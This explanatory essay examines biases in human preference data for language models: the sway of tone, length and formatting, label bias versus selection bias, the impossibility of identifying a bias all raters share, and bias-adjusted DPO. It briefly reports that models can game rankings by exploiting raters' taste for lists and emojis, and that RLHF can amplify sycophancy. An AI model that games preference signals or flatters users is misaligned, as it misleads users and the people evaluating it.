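In 2025 the site, now called Arena, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. A language model rated the tone of the chatbot's responses in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Adjusting for style, emojis and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

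Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, so raters don't simply prefer cheerfulness. Arena attributes this to users who ask the model to insult them and like it when it does. The win rates also compare answers from different models, so a friendly answer may have won for another reason. Arena acknowledges that positive tone and quality may go together.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), language models can exploit a preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis to rise in rankings such as Chatbot Arena's.

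The French government runs a similar site, mainly for French speakers, which had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, even when the information is no better. They attribute many such biases to "human judgment tendencies rather than annotation errors" and expect them to be hard to remove during collection. They cite earlier research for these claims and do not measure the effects in their own votes.

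Their distinction makes sense especially for a site where volunteers choose whichever answer they prefer. If no rule forbids rewarding emojis, a vote for the answer with more of them breaks no instruction, though it could still be a mistake in some other sense. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that some voters don't read both answers carefully. Length or layout may decide those votes because it is visible at a glance.

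### Why style might stand in for quality

Raters may have all three preferences because they use features they can see quickly to estimate qualities that take time to check. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people looking for shortcuts will rely more on fluent or complex language than on factual accuracy. Facts are also harder to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their raters reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

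Their raters had little time to check the answers. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they searched for errors, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. In that time they had to look for at least seven kinds of error in both answers and verify the facts using Wikipedia or Google, whereas they could notice a confident tone just by reading.

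Psychologists have studied similar shortcuts in other settings. Chen and colleagues draw on the lens model of judgment, in which a person can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly and infers it from cues that are only partly reliable. In research on processing fluency, people form a better impression of a message when it is easy to read, whatever its substance, which could help explain the appeal of headings and lists. Psychologists have also long known that a general impression of something affects ratings of its particular attributes, as happened with the answers to the wrong prompt.

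Hosking and colleagues draw on research showing that listeners judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness partly by style. One study they cite found that people consider non-native speakers less credible. They wanted to know whether assertive written answers gain credibility in a similar way. Most of this research did not involve chatbots, so it makes this explanation of raters' preferences plausible but does not confirm it.

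PRISM provides some evidence that raters favour long and formatted answers. After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had scored highest in the first round on several qualities. Longer answers got higher ratings for being "factual and informative", and answers with lists and headings got higher ratings for helpfulness. The correlations were weak, however, and "factual and informative" combines accuracy with amount of information. A longer answer often contains more information, even if none of it is more likely to be true. Participants also gave these ratings after choosing the answer, so some may have been justifying their choice.

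If raters rely on style because checking takes effort, getting them to check should reduce that reliance. Hosking and colleagues found a sign of this in their first experiment, where quality scores followed errors more closely among people who had just looked for errors than among people who had only scored quality. They didn't test whether looking for errors also weakened the effect of tone.

Wu and Aji's results suggest a limit to this remedy. They proposed scoring different aspects of an answer separately instead of giving one overall score. This significantly improved evaluation by language models, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve evaluation by crowdworkers. Asking about accuracy separately can remind people to consider it, but they may still lack the time or knowledge to find errors.

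### What people say they value and what they reward

Raters who use length as a shortcut may not realise it. PRISM allows a partial test, because participants rated how important various qualities were to them before they saw any answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factual, informative answers averaged 88.7. The survey did not cover length or formatting.

Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, and tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded its feature more. On average, the correlation was close to zero. But the features were crude. For example, the feature for factual and informative answers was the frequency of numbers and capitalised words, which can't distinguish a true statement from a false one.

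They then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. This time, people who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but the link was to perceived qualities, and those perceptions may depend partly on length and formatting.

More specific statements were a better guide to the effect of length. After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for brevity in other conversations rewarded length less, but only by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in these requests, compared with an average reward for length of 5.56 points. Many people who say they want shorter answers may therefore still rate longer ones higher. The size of the difference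 is uncertain because the software that identified the requests missed most of the indirect ones.

The reasons people gave for choosing an answer revealed even less about length. They closely matched how well people thought the answer did on the quality in question, but were almost unrelated to how much longer it was than the alternatives. This matters for preference datasets whose raters explain their choices, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, because a rater influenced by length may sincerely write that an answer was informative.

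Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average reward was 0.23 standard deviations of each person's ratings, and its standard deviation across people was 0.17. If the rewards follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would rate shorter answers higher, other things being equal. These figures depend on a statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that the differences are stable. With a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could not reliably identify which participants preferred length more strongly.

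## Skewed examples, wrong labels and legitimate preferences

Calling a taste for long or formatted answers a bias means claiming that raters should have chosen differently. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, make this comparison explicit by defining each kind of bias as a gap between an actual distribution, in a dataset or in a model's predictions, and an "ideal distribution", which researchers have to choose for their intended use. The choice is fairly easy for NLI labels, but it is often the main point in dispute for preference labels.

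### Departures from an ideal distribution

Shah and colleagues write about human attributes, such as an author's age or gender. In their notation, A is the attribute, Y is the label and Ŷ is a model's prediction of the label. Q is an actual distribution and P is an ideal one. The subscript s marks the source of the training data, and t marks the target population for which people will use the model.

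Selection bias: Q(A_s) differs from P(A_t)

Label bias: Q(Y_s | A_s) differs from P(Y_s | A_s)

Overamplification: Q(Ŷ_s | A_s) differs from Q(Y_s | A_s), although Q(Y_s | A_s) matches P(Y_t | A_t)

Their example of selection bias is grammar-analysis software, which developers traditionally trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. It works best on the language of middle-aged white men, who wrote most of those articles. For label bias, they cite research in which annotators labelling hate speech made more mistakes on posts by Black writers because they didn't consider the writers' background and ways of speaking. Overamplification can happen even when the examples and labels are sound. In one set of image captions, 58% of those describing a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but models trained on such data predicted women 63% of the time.

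For annotation artifacts and raters' habits, the attribute has to be a feature of the text instead, such as the word "not" or the difference in length between two answers. The formula for label bias can then apply even when every label is correct. Suppose an ideal NLI dataset has 300 hypotheses containing "not", 100 under each label. Crowdworkers who tend to use "not" when writing contradictions might instead write 200 contradictions with it and 50 hypotheses for each of the other labels, all correctly labelled. The share of contradictions among hypotheses with "not" then rises from one third to two thirds. Careless labelling of the ideal 300 could have the same result, if people marked 50 of the entailed and 50 of the neutral hypotheses as contradictions. Q(Y | A) is identical in the two datasets, so the formula would apply to both.

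Looking at the whole example x, instead of one feature of it, separates the two faults. Any labelled dataset has a joint distribution that factors as

q(x, y) = q(x) × q(y | x)

In NLI, x is the premise and hypothesis, and y is the label. In preference data, x is the prompt and its two answers, and y is the rater's choice. Selection bias means that q(x), the mix of examples, differs from the ideal p(x). Label bias means that q(y | x), the labels a given example receives, differs from the ideal p(y | x). The equation holds whichever part people produced first, so it applies to SNLI even though workers received the label before they wrote the hypothesis.

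Overamplification arises in the trained model. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good by the chosen standard, so the longer one should win half the time. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the model predicts that they will choose it 70% of the time, the rise from 50% to 60% is label bias and the rise from 60% to 70% is overamplification. Shah and colleagues use the term only where the training labels match the ideal, but here it also covers a model that exaggerates a bias already in its labels.

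NLI artifacts belong mainly to q(x) because, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, they don't make any particular example incorrect. The doubtful labels in SNLI and MultiNLI are a smaller fault and belong to q(y | x). The ideal mix of examples is harder to define, because sentences written on request don't represent any natural population. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across the labels rather than eliminating them. They also point out that the easily guessed examples contain real inferences. A dataset with no link between general words and entailment, for example, would no longer test whether a model can infer that a dog is an animal. Shah and colleagues allow for such cases by letting researchers specify a direction of improvement when they can't agree on a complete ideal.

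A rater's trust in a confident falsehood affects q(y | x), the distribution of labels given the example. If the standard is truth and a rater prefers a false answer to a correct one, the label is wrong even if the pair is representative. Preference data can also have selection bias, for instance when the stronger of two models also writes longer answers. Neither fault is therefore specific to one kind of dataset, and a single dataset can have both.

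### What a preference label is supposed to record

SNLI's instructions to crowdworkers outline p(y | x), and although people disagree about some pairs, they are at least trying to answer the same question. A choice between two answers, however, could be right because the rater likes the chosen answer more, because it helps the user more, or because it fits a written guideline better.

Developers don't always make clear whether they want raters' own preferences or judgments that follow guidelines. *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on Meta's chat models, says raters selected the output they preferred, but also describes its more than one million comparisons as made by people applying specified guidelines. The guidelines for helpfulness and safety were separate, so the same answer could correctly be preferred under one and rejected under the other.

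*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so a rater who departs from what the designers would have said is mistaken. In the second, raters provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, raters have the authority to decide, even if the designers disagree, because they represent the wider public.

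Coyne finds the first role in InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, OpenAI's. They also tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as asking for evidence. But even InstructGPT's raters were told broadly to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own view. If raters interpret it differently, their labels mix several standards, which he thinks may partly explain why they so often disagree.

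What people prefer can differ greatly from what benefits them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people solve 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, participants saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help them solve it more accurately or quickly. The software then gave them one plan at random, regardless of their choice. The team estimated how helpful each plan was from users' accuracy and speed, adjusting for differences in skill.

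The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Guessing would give 50% for both. Individual tastes don't explain the poor match, because people mostly did no better with the plan they had chosen themselves. The percentages may understate how well people judge, because each plan had only about seven attempts. The estimate of which plan was better must therefore sometimes be wrong, and these errors pull the agreement towards 50%. The plans were also checked by hand in advance, so many pairs may have differed little in value. Even so, the participants were asked to predict which plan would help more, and their choices predicted this poorly.

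Benefit may still be the wrong standard for some purposes. Balepur and colleagues warn that training models only on what helps people could be paternalistic, and they say users' preferences still matter.

### Four answers to judge

Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to take. One answer confidently gives the wrong dose, and the other gives the right dose with some hedging. A rater who chooses the first answer has made a mistake if the standard is what benefits the person asking, or any guideline that puts truth first. The choice is doubtful even as a record of the rater's own preference, because the rater presumably liked the answer for seeming correct and would reject it on learning that it was wrong.

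Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, give an exact ideal for such cases. A reward model that is competent at a task should score answers in this order:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, direct)

The same order can serve as a standard for raters. Under it, confidence raises the rank of a right answer and lowers the rank of a wrong one, so preferring assertive answers is not always a label bias. It is a bias when raters choose the confident wrong dose. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that an assertive tone leads raters to overlook errors, which might explain such a choice.

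A longer answer may be better or worse depending on what the extra words contain. In a second case, they add useful information, and in a third, they repeat what the answer has already covered. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate these sources of appeal. They assume that the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as judged by an evaluator e, increases with the sum of two parts:

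Q_e(z | x) ∝ D_e(z | x) + H_e(z | x)

Here Q stands for quality, not a distribution. D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, but not on length. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The team measures it by conditional entropy, which is how much information the text contains that the instruction doesn't already determine.

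The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer 805 instructions in several styles, then had GPT-4 compare each version with its ordinary answers. Answers that covered the subject in detail won more than half of these comparisons, and concise ones won fewer. Extra length alone did not help, at least in this experiment. Pasting the ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details did substantially worse than the ordinary ones, although the researchers had kept their measured information about the same.

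In another test, the team generated answers of set lengths and compared them with the ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words. Answers of up to 200 words won 20.7% of the time and those of 600 to 800 words won 71.2%, but the rate fell to 67.0% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words. The team attributes the fall to very long answers being less desirable, for instance because they are inconsistent.

GPT-4 is a questionable stand-in for human raters, especially when it judges its own writing, so Hu and colleagues had 25 people who worked with language models repeat some of the comparisons. They chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%, close to GPT-4's 65.8% and 16.0%. When the rival answer was in the same 200-word length range, they chose the detailed answers 56.0% of the time and the concise ones 29.6%. Length, or something that came with it, had evidently accounted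 for much of the gap. But the human raters did not judge the pasted answers, so the evidence that repetitive answers lose comes from GPT-4 alone.

The split into desirability and information also doesn't show whether a rater is biased. Desirability is whatever makes the evaluator accept an answer, so a repetitive answer would be desirable to a rater who enjoys repetition. Entropy doesn't distinguish true information from false, or useful details from useless ones. The experiments show that both parts affect the outcome, but not that they add up as the formula assumes.

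Judging the second and third cases requires one of the outside standards. If the extra information is correct and the user needs it, a label that favours the longer answer is right by the standard of benefit. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. The repetitive answer wastes the reader's time and breaks the rule against rambling in the guidelines for InstructGPT's final raters, so preferring it is an error by both benefit and guideline. Labels therefore have a length bias by a given standard if length still affects the choice between answers that are equal in everything that counts under that standard.

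People can disagree about what the standard should count. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same. This is a sensible way to stop wordiness from outweighing correctness, but someone who only wants the result is worse off with 477 words. A guideline meant to save users' time would allow a preference for the shorter solution, while one meant for pupils learning the method might favour the longer.

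In the fourth case, two answers contain the same recipe, one as a paragraph and the other as a bulleted list of steps. A cook who keeps looking back at the screen can probably find their place more easily in the list. If so, the layout makes the answer more useful, and a rater can correctly prefer it for that reason. Raters who were required to ignore formatting would label this pair incorrectly.

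Balepur and colleagues' experiment with plans is the closest evidence on this case, and it suggests some caution about how well people can judge it. For one maths question, every user preferred a plan that looked neatly structured but led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Across the maths questions, people favoured plans with fewer steps and less varied wording, which the team thinks looked more orderly, but neither feature predicted which plan helped. People also favoured shorter plans on trivia questions, where those plans did tend to help more, so the same preference can be justified for one kind of task and not for another.

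The experiment didn't compare a list with a paragraph, because all of the plans were in steps and users saw them one step at a time. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give cooks the same recipe in both layouts and count their mistakes, since asking which version looks clearer would measure their preference again.

### When people simply like formatting

Someone might object that this asks too much of preference data. If people consistently like headings and bullet points, labels that favour this formatting record what the developer set out to measure. In the terms used above, q(y | x) already matches p(y | x), so there is no label bias to remove. Researchers who "correct" the labels would be replacing the public's taste with their own. Coyne's analysis gives the objection some support because he holds that questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited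 or neutral, have no objectively correct answer.

The objection holds if the goal is to predict what people will choose. A company that wants to know which layout its customers like has no reason to treat their preference as an error. But many preference datasets ask which answer is more helpful, and a rater can be wrong about that. Balepur and colleagues' participants were answering such a question when they all chose the plan that failed.

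Consistent labels aren't necessarily valid either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person may hold a genuine preference and give the same judgments month after month, but their labels measure something other than what the developer intended. Tests that repeat or reword a question can't detect the mismatch. The same would be true of someone who always took "helpful" to mean "well laid out".

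Some preferences may also be less stable than the objection assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". But there is little to judge in a greeting, and the team accepts that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. They didn't test formatting, so their results are only a reason to check whether a preference for it is stable.

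A more useful check would be to tell raters what the formatting did or did not achieve. Some may choose a bulleted answer because they assume an orderly answer is a careful one. If they change their minds after learning that its content is no better, or that it contains an error, their first choice was a mistaken judgment of quality. Others will still want the bullets because they find them pleasant or convenient, and for them the formatting is a preference in its own right.

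A developer can still decide against that preference. Coyne argues that companies have a legitimate interest in how their models sound and may set the style without consulting anyone else. He recommends collecting judgments of style separately from judgments of factual accuracy, for which raters provide evidence and designers usually know no better than they do. If a company's guideline calls for plain paragraphs, a label that favors a response for its bullets is wrong by that guideline, however many people share the taste. The same label is correct if it is meant to record what people like, and changing it would then make the data less accurate.

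## Why preference labels cannot reveal a bias all raters share

Before correcting labels that favour long or formatted answers, a developer needs to know how much of the raters' preference is a mistake. The argument that votes can't supply this figure when every rater leans the same way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A preference label records which answer seemed better to the rater.
2. A shared bias adds the same amount to how good an answer with a certain feature seems, whoever the rater is.
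3. The dataset contains the prompts, the answers and the choices, but no separate measure of how good the answers are.
4. Therefore, a feature that really improves answers and a shared bias towards that feature can fit the data equally well.

Real merit and bias both raise how good an answer seems, and the choices depend only on the total.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is longer. In world A, the two answers are equally good, but raters add 0.5 points to the longer one. In world B, raters are unbiased and the longer answer is better by 0.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer wins with probability σ(0.5), or 62.2%, in both worlds, so its expected record is 622 wins and 378 losses in each.

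Collecting more votes would make the 62.2% estimate more precise but would give no evidence about which world it came from. Taking a majority vote would make the preference look stronger. If three raters judged each pair independently, the longer answer would win the majority 68% of the time in both worlds.

Suppose the developer balances the data by keeping all 378 pairs that the shorter answer won and a random 378 of the 622 that the longer one won. Length no longer predicts the choice in the remaining 756 pairs. In world A, this corrects the labels, and a reward model that fits them will give equally good answers equal scores. In world B, it erases a real difference in quality. If both merit and bias contributed, with 0.2 points of merit and 0.3 of bias, the developer would need to keep about 462 of the longer answer's wins. Rebalancing can therefore remove a bias from preference labels,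 but the developer has to know the size of the bias, which can't be determined from the labels.

For comparison, an invented inference dataset has 300 hypotheses containing "not", of which 240 are contradictions, 30 are neutral and 30 are entailments. Dropping 210 of the contradictions leaves 30 of these hypotheses under each label, so "not" no longer predicts the label. The 90 remaining labels are still correct, because each depends only on its own premise and hypothesis. The developer loses 210 good examples and still has to decide that "not" should be equally common under each label. A poor decision would make the dataset less representative, but it wouldn't make any label wrong.

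Dropping contradictions changes q(x), the mix of examples, but not q(y | x). Dropping pairs that the longer answer won does change q(y | x), because either answer can win the same kind of pair. The contrast is less sharp for inference pairs on which people disagree, because if a developer drops those pairs according to their recorded labels, the remaining labels will no longer reflect how opinion was split.

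### Whether the premises hold

Some labels don't record a judgment of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues compare preference collection with opinion surveys, in which people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues expect similar problems mainly on contested matters such as harm or political neutrality. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

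Raters who choose at random or without an opinion weaken the data, but they don't make a shared bias easier to find. Random choices pull the longer answer's 62.2% win rate towards 50%, while raters who have no opinion and pick the longer answer push it up. Both effects occur whether longer answers are actually better or raters share a bias towards length. Removing inconsistent raters would not exclude those who pick the longer answer every time they have no opinion.

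Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a model can reasonably learn this as a weak preference. They object when the variation depends on something the model should not learn, such as the order in which the answers appear. But whether the model should learn preferences based on length is in dispute.

Raters do not all have the same bias. PRISM's participants, for example, differed in how much they rewarded length. The average bias matters most for the trained model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. They explain that if these effects are independent and average to zero, they act like noise and fade as the dataset grows. If conditions push most raters in the same direction, the average shift remains, even when the raters never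 influence one another. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and has no measurements showing that it happens.

Raters may also share a bias towards answers that endorse the user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if this bias leads the reward model to give such answers higher scores on average, even weak training on those scores makes the language model agree with users more. Their analysis concerns prompts in which the user's belief is false, so someone who knows the facts can distinguish this bias from a preference for better answers, but no comparable fact settles how long an answer should be.

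According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis often include timestamps as well as choices, and sometimes identify the raters, but they usually don't record workload, breaks or what a rater had seen earlier. Such details, when recorded, can reveal a bias that depends on them. For example, if answers are shown in random order and that order is recorded, a preference for the first answer will show up because the same answer appears in both positions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites 1970s versions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow for such order effects.

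A preference for length is harder to isolate because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears. Timestamps might show that raters choose long answers more often late in a shift, but not whether their earlier or later choices were right. Nor could timestamps reveal a bias that stayed the same all day. The premise that the developer has only raters' choices as evidence fails more clearly when a program can check whether answers are correct, as with many mathematics problems.

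### What the votes determine

Ferrara and colleagues give the argument an exact form by adding a bias to the Bradley-Terry model for each rater k:

P(rater k chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) + θₖδ(y₁) − r(x, y₂) − θₖδ(y₂))

Here r is the true quality of an answer, δ is 1 if the answer has the feature in question and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is how many points rater k adds for that feature. If only y₁ has it, the expression inside σ is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + θₖ. Now add some number c to the quality of every answer with the feature, and subtract c from every rater's bias. The expression becomes

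r(x, y₁) + c − r(x, y₂) + θₖ − c

and the two changes cancel. The same happens for every pair and every rater, so both accounts give each vote exactly the same probability.

In another invented case, two raters compare answers that are equally good apart from length. One chooses the longer answer 71% of the time and the other 52.5%, which correspond to preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 points. If length has no value, these preferences are their biases. If length is worth 0.5 points, one rater is biased towards it by 0.4 points and the other against it by 0.4. The raters differ by 0.8 points in both cases, but their average bias is 0.5 points in the first and zero in the second.

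Theorem 3 of the paper shows that c is the only new ambiguity the bias terms introduce. The votes otherwise leave open only shifts that raise the scores of both answers in a pair equally, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't detect either. Corollary 4 shows that the votes determine how each rater's bias differs from the average, but not the average itself.

The theorem requires that shared comparisons link all the raters, directly or through other raters. Two raters are linked if they judged the same pair of answers and only one of those answers has the feature. If the raters fall into separate unlinked groups, each group has its own unknown constant. Assigning pairs at random normally links all the raters.

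A shared bias can go undetected even if its size varies with the prompt and the answer, because the proof lets quality vary with them in any way. If all raters favoured length more strongly for some prompts than for others, the developer could still attribute the entire pattern to length being more useful for those prompts. To rule that out, the developer would have to assume something about quality in advance.

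### Removing a bias that the developer names

Ferrara and colleagues built a training method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), on this formula. The developer first names the feature that should not count. Training then estimates the bias towards that feature while adjusting the language model, and developers use only the language model afterwards. A vote for an answer with the feature changes the model less than in ordinary DPO, because bias explains part of the choice, while a vote against the bias changes it more. Votes on pairs that don't differ in the feature count as usual.

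To test the method on a known bias, the team took answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and added signatures with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters voted according to the formula above. On average, they added about one point for a woman's name and about one for a name associated with Black people, although a third of them tended to favor names associated with white people. If two copies of an answer differed only in the gender of the name, a rater with the average bias would choose the one signed with a woman's name about 73% of the time.

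The experiment's language model with half a billion parameters initially used each group of names about equally. After ordinary DPO, it gave women's names a probability of 0.96 and names associated with Black people a probability of 0.99. BA-DPO, with a single bias estimate for each feature, reduced these to 0.55 and 0.61. For both features, in this model and in one with eight billion parameters, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused.

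The trained model can favour a name far more strongly than the raters did because training rewards it for producing high-scoring answers, not for matching the raters' proportions. If a feature adds c points to an answer's score, the ideal solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of producing that feature by e^(c/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, as in these experiments, half a point multiplies the odds by about 148, so a model that began by producing the feature 50% of the time would end up producing it over 99% of the time.

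Estimating a separate bias for every rater made almost no difference to the trained model. The estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race, but these correlations test only the differences between raters, since adding the same amount to every estimate would leave them unchanged. Another method, which gives more weight to whichever group of raters the model fits worst, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because it relies on disagreement between groups and a shared bias doesn't cause any.

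The simulated raters followed exactly the formula that BA-DPO assumes, which made the test favourable to the method. BA-DPO also needed both features to be specified. When the team specified only gender, the method removed 28% of the shift towards women's names and left the other shift almost unchanged.

For a test with real people, the team used MultiPref, in which 227 identified raters compared pairs of answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won 73% of the votes. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average and the larger model's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase.

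Nobody planted this bias, so there is no known true value to compare with the result. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer is sometimes better, and that token counts therefore can't show whether the method stopped in the right place. They instead measure how much better the trained model predicts raters' choices when the answers differ in length than when they don't. For the smaller model, this gap fell from 13 percentage points to 2 or less. But the gap is calculated from the same raters' votes. If longer answers really were better, a model that had correctly learned this would also predict choices better when the answers differ in length, and removing what it had learned would close the gap just as well.

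### Where the missing number comes from

BA-DPO produces one particular model even though the votes don't determine c. By default, it starts from the reference model, which DPO's penalty keeps the trained model close to, and sets every bias to zero. During training, most of the shared preference goes into the bias estimate, so the language model uses the feature about as often as the reference model does. Ferrara and colleagues call this starting point an anchor and describe choosing it as a normative decision.

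The default suits world A. In world B, with length named as the feature, it would treat the real half-point advantage as rater bias and remove it. The anchor also preserves any leaning the reference model already has. For instance, the larger model initially gave women's names a probability of 0.465, and BA-DPO brought it back to 0.49, slightly below an even split.

Even the division between bias and quality depends partly on how training is set up. In one check on the smaller model, the team trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and BA-DPO removed 93% of the gender shift and 84% of the race shift. With the same votes but a learning rate four times as high, it removed only 72% and 55%, because the language model learned part of the bias before the bias estimate had grown.

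Developers can also choose a target. An even split is an obvious candidate for names, but length has no equally obvious target. For names, the team took models that DPO had already biased and trained them further on their own answers, with an adjustment calculated to produce equal rates. The average probabilities fell from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47 without new votes. Another option, which the team leaves for later work, is to collect some judgments from people known to be unbiased. Setting their biases to zero would determine everyone else's, but the developer would need evidence other than the votes that these people were unbiased.

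### Pairs of equal length

Comparing only answers of the same length seems to avoid the problem. If both answers in a pair are long, a rater who adds 0.5 points for length adds it to both, and the bias cancels:

σ(r(x, y₁) + 0.5 − r(x, y₂) − 0.5) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The choice then depends on the other qualities of the answers. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and it would learn the same thing in world A and world B.

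However, matching answers by length also cancels any real value of length. Suppose a dataset shows only that a correct 100-word answer beats an incorrect 100-word answer, and that a correct 300-word answer beats an incorrect 300-word one. It contains no evidence about whether the correct answer should have 100 words or 300. Adding ten points to the score of every 300-word answer would not change the predicted result of any comparison in the data. A model trained on these pairs may still score one length higher than the other, but that difference will come from the model's starting point or from accidents of training. Matching therefore keeps an additive length bias out of the labels, but it doesn't teach the model how long its answers should be.

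The cancellation also depends on the bias being a fixed bonus. If long answers make errors harder to find, a rater may miss a false statement in a long answer that they would have noticed in a short one. Pairing it with another long answer doesn't make the error easier to find. Tone could have the same effect, since Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked far more errors in assertive answers. Two assertive answers, one true and one false, might look about equally good to them. Their preference would then be weaker evidence of which answer is accurate, even though both answers had the same tone.

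Exact matches in length are also rare. Ferrara and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of comparisons in MultiPref would count as matched if both answers had to have the same word count. With their threshold, a length ratio of 1.5, about 41% of the votes concern matched pairs, but one answer may still be nearly 50% longer than the other.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives each action's value to that person in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The preference for longer answers belongs to the planner in world A and to the reward function in world B.

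Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. They prove that even then, any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one can always imagine a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. They connect this result with David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

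Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person values nothing and merely follows a rule, or that the person is perfectly rational and values exactly the actions they take. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to describe many human biases in detail, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and do not prove it.

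Simplicity also fails to separate a realistic account of a rater from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra instructions and predicts the same behaviour. A rater who wants good answers and usually chooses them would behave exactly like one who wants bad answers and usually fails to choose them.

The paper illustrates this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely combination would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing with great confidence. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be treating his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions in this situation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that seeing what she does when she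 knows Bob's cards would normally settle the question, but only because observers already assume a great deal about how people think.

Ferrara and colleagues assume much more about raters, namely that they follow the Bradley-Terry model and add a fixed bonus for each named feature. These assumptions reduce the ambiguity from the whole reward function to one number per feature, plus the constants that ordinary comparisons can't determine.

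Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider their result a reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational. They often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Some of the assumptions needed to interpret preference data may be fairly uncontroversial, for example that the name under an answer doesn't make it more helpful, but it is harder to agree on how much value an extra paragraph adds.

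## What a partial-input test shows in each setting

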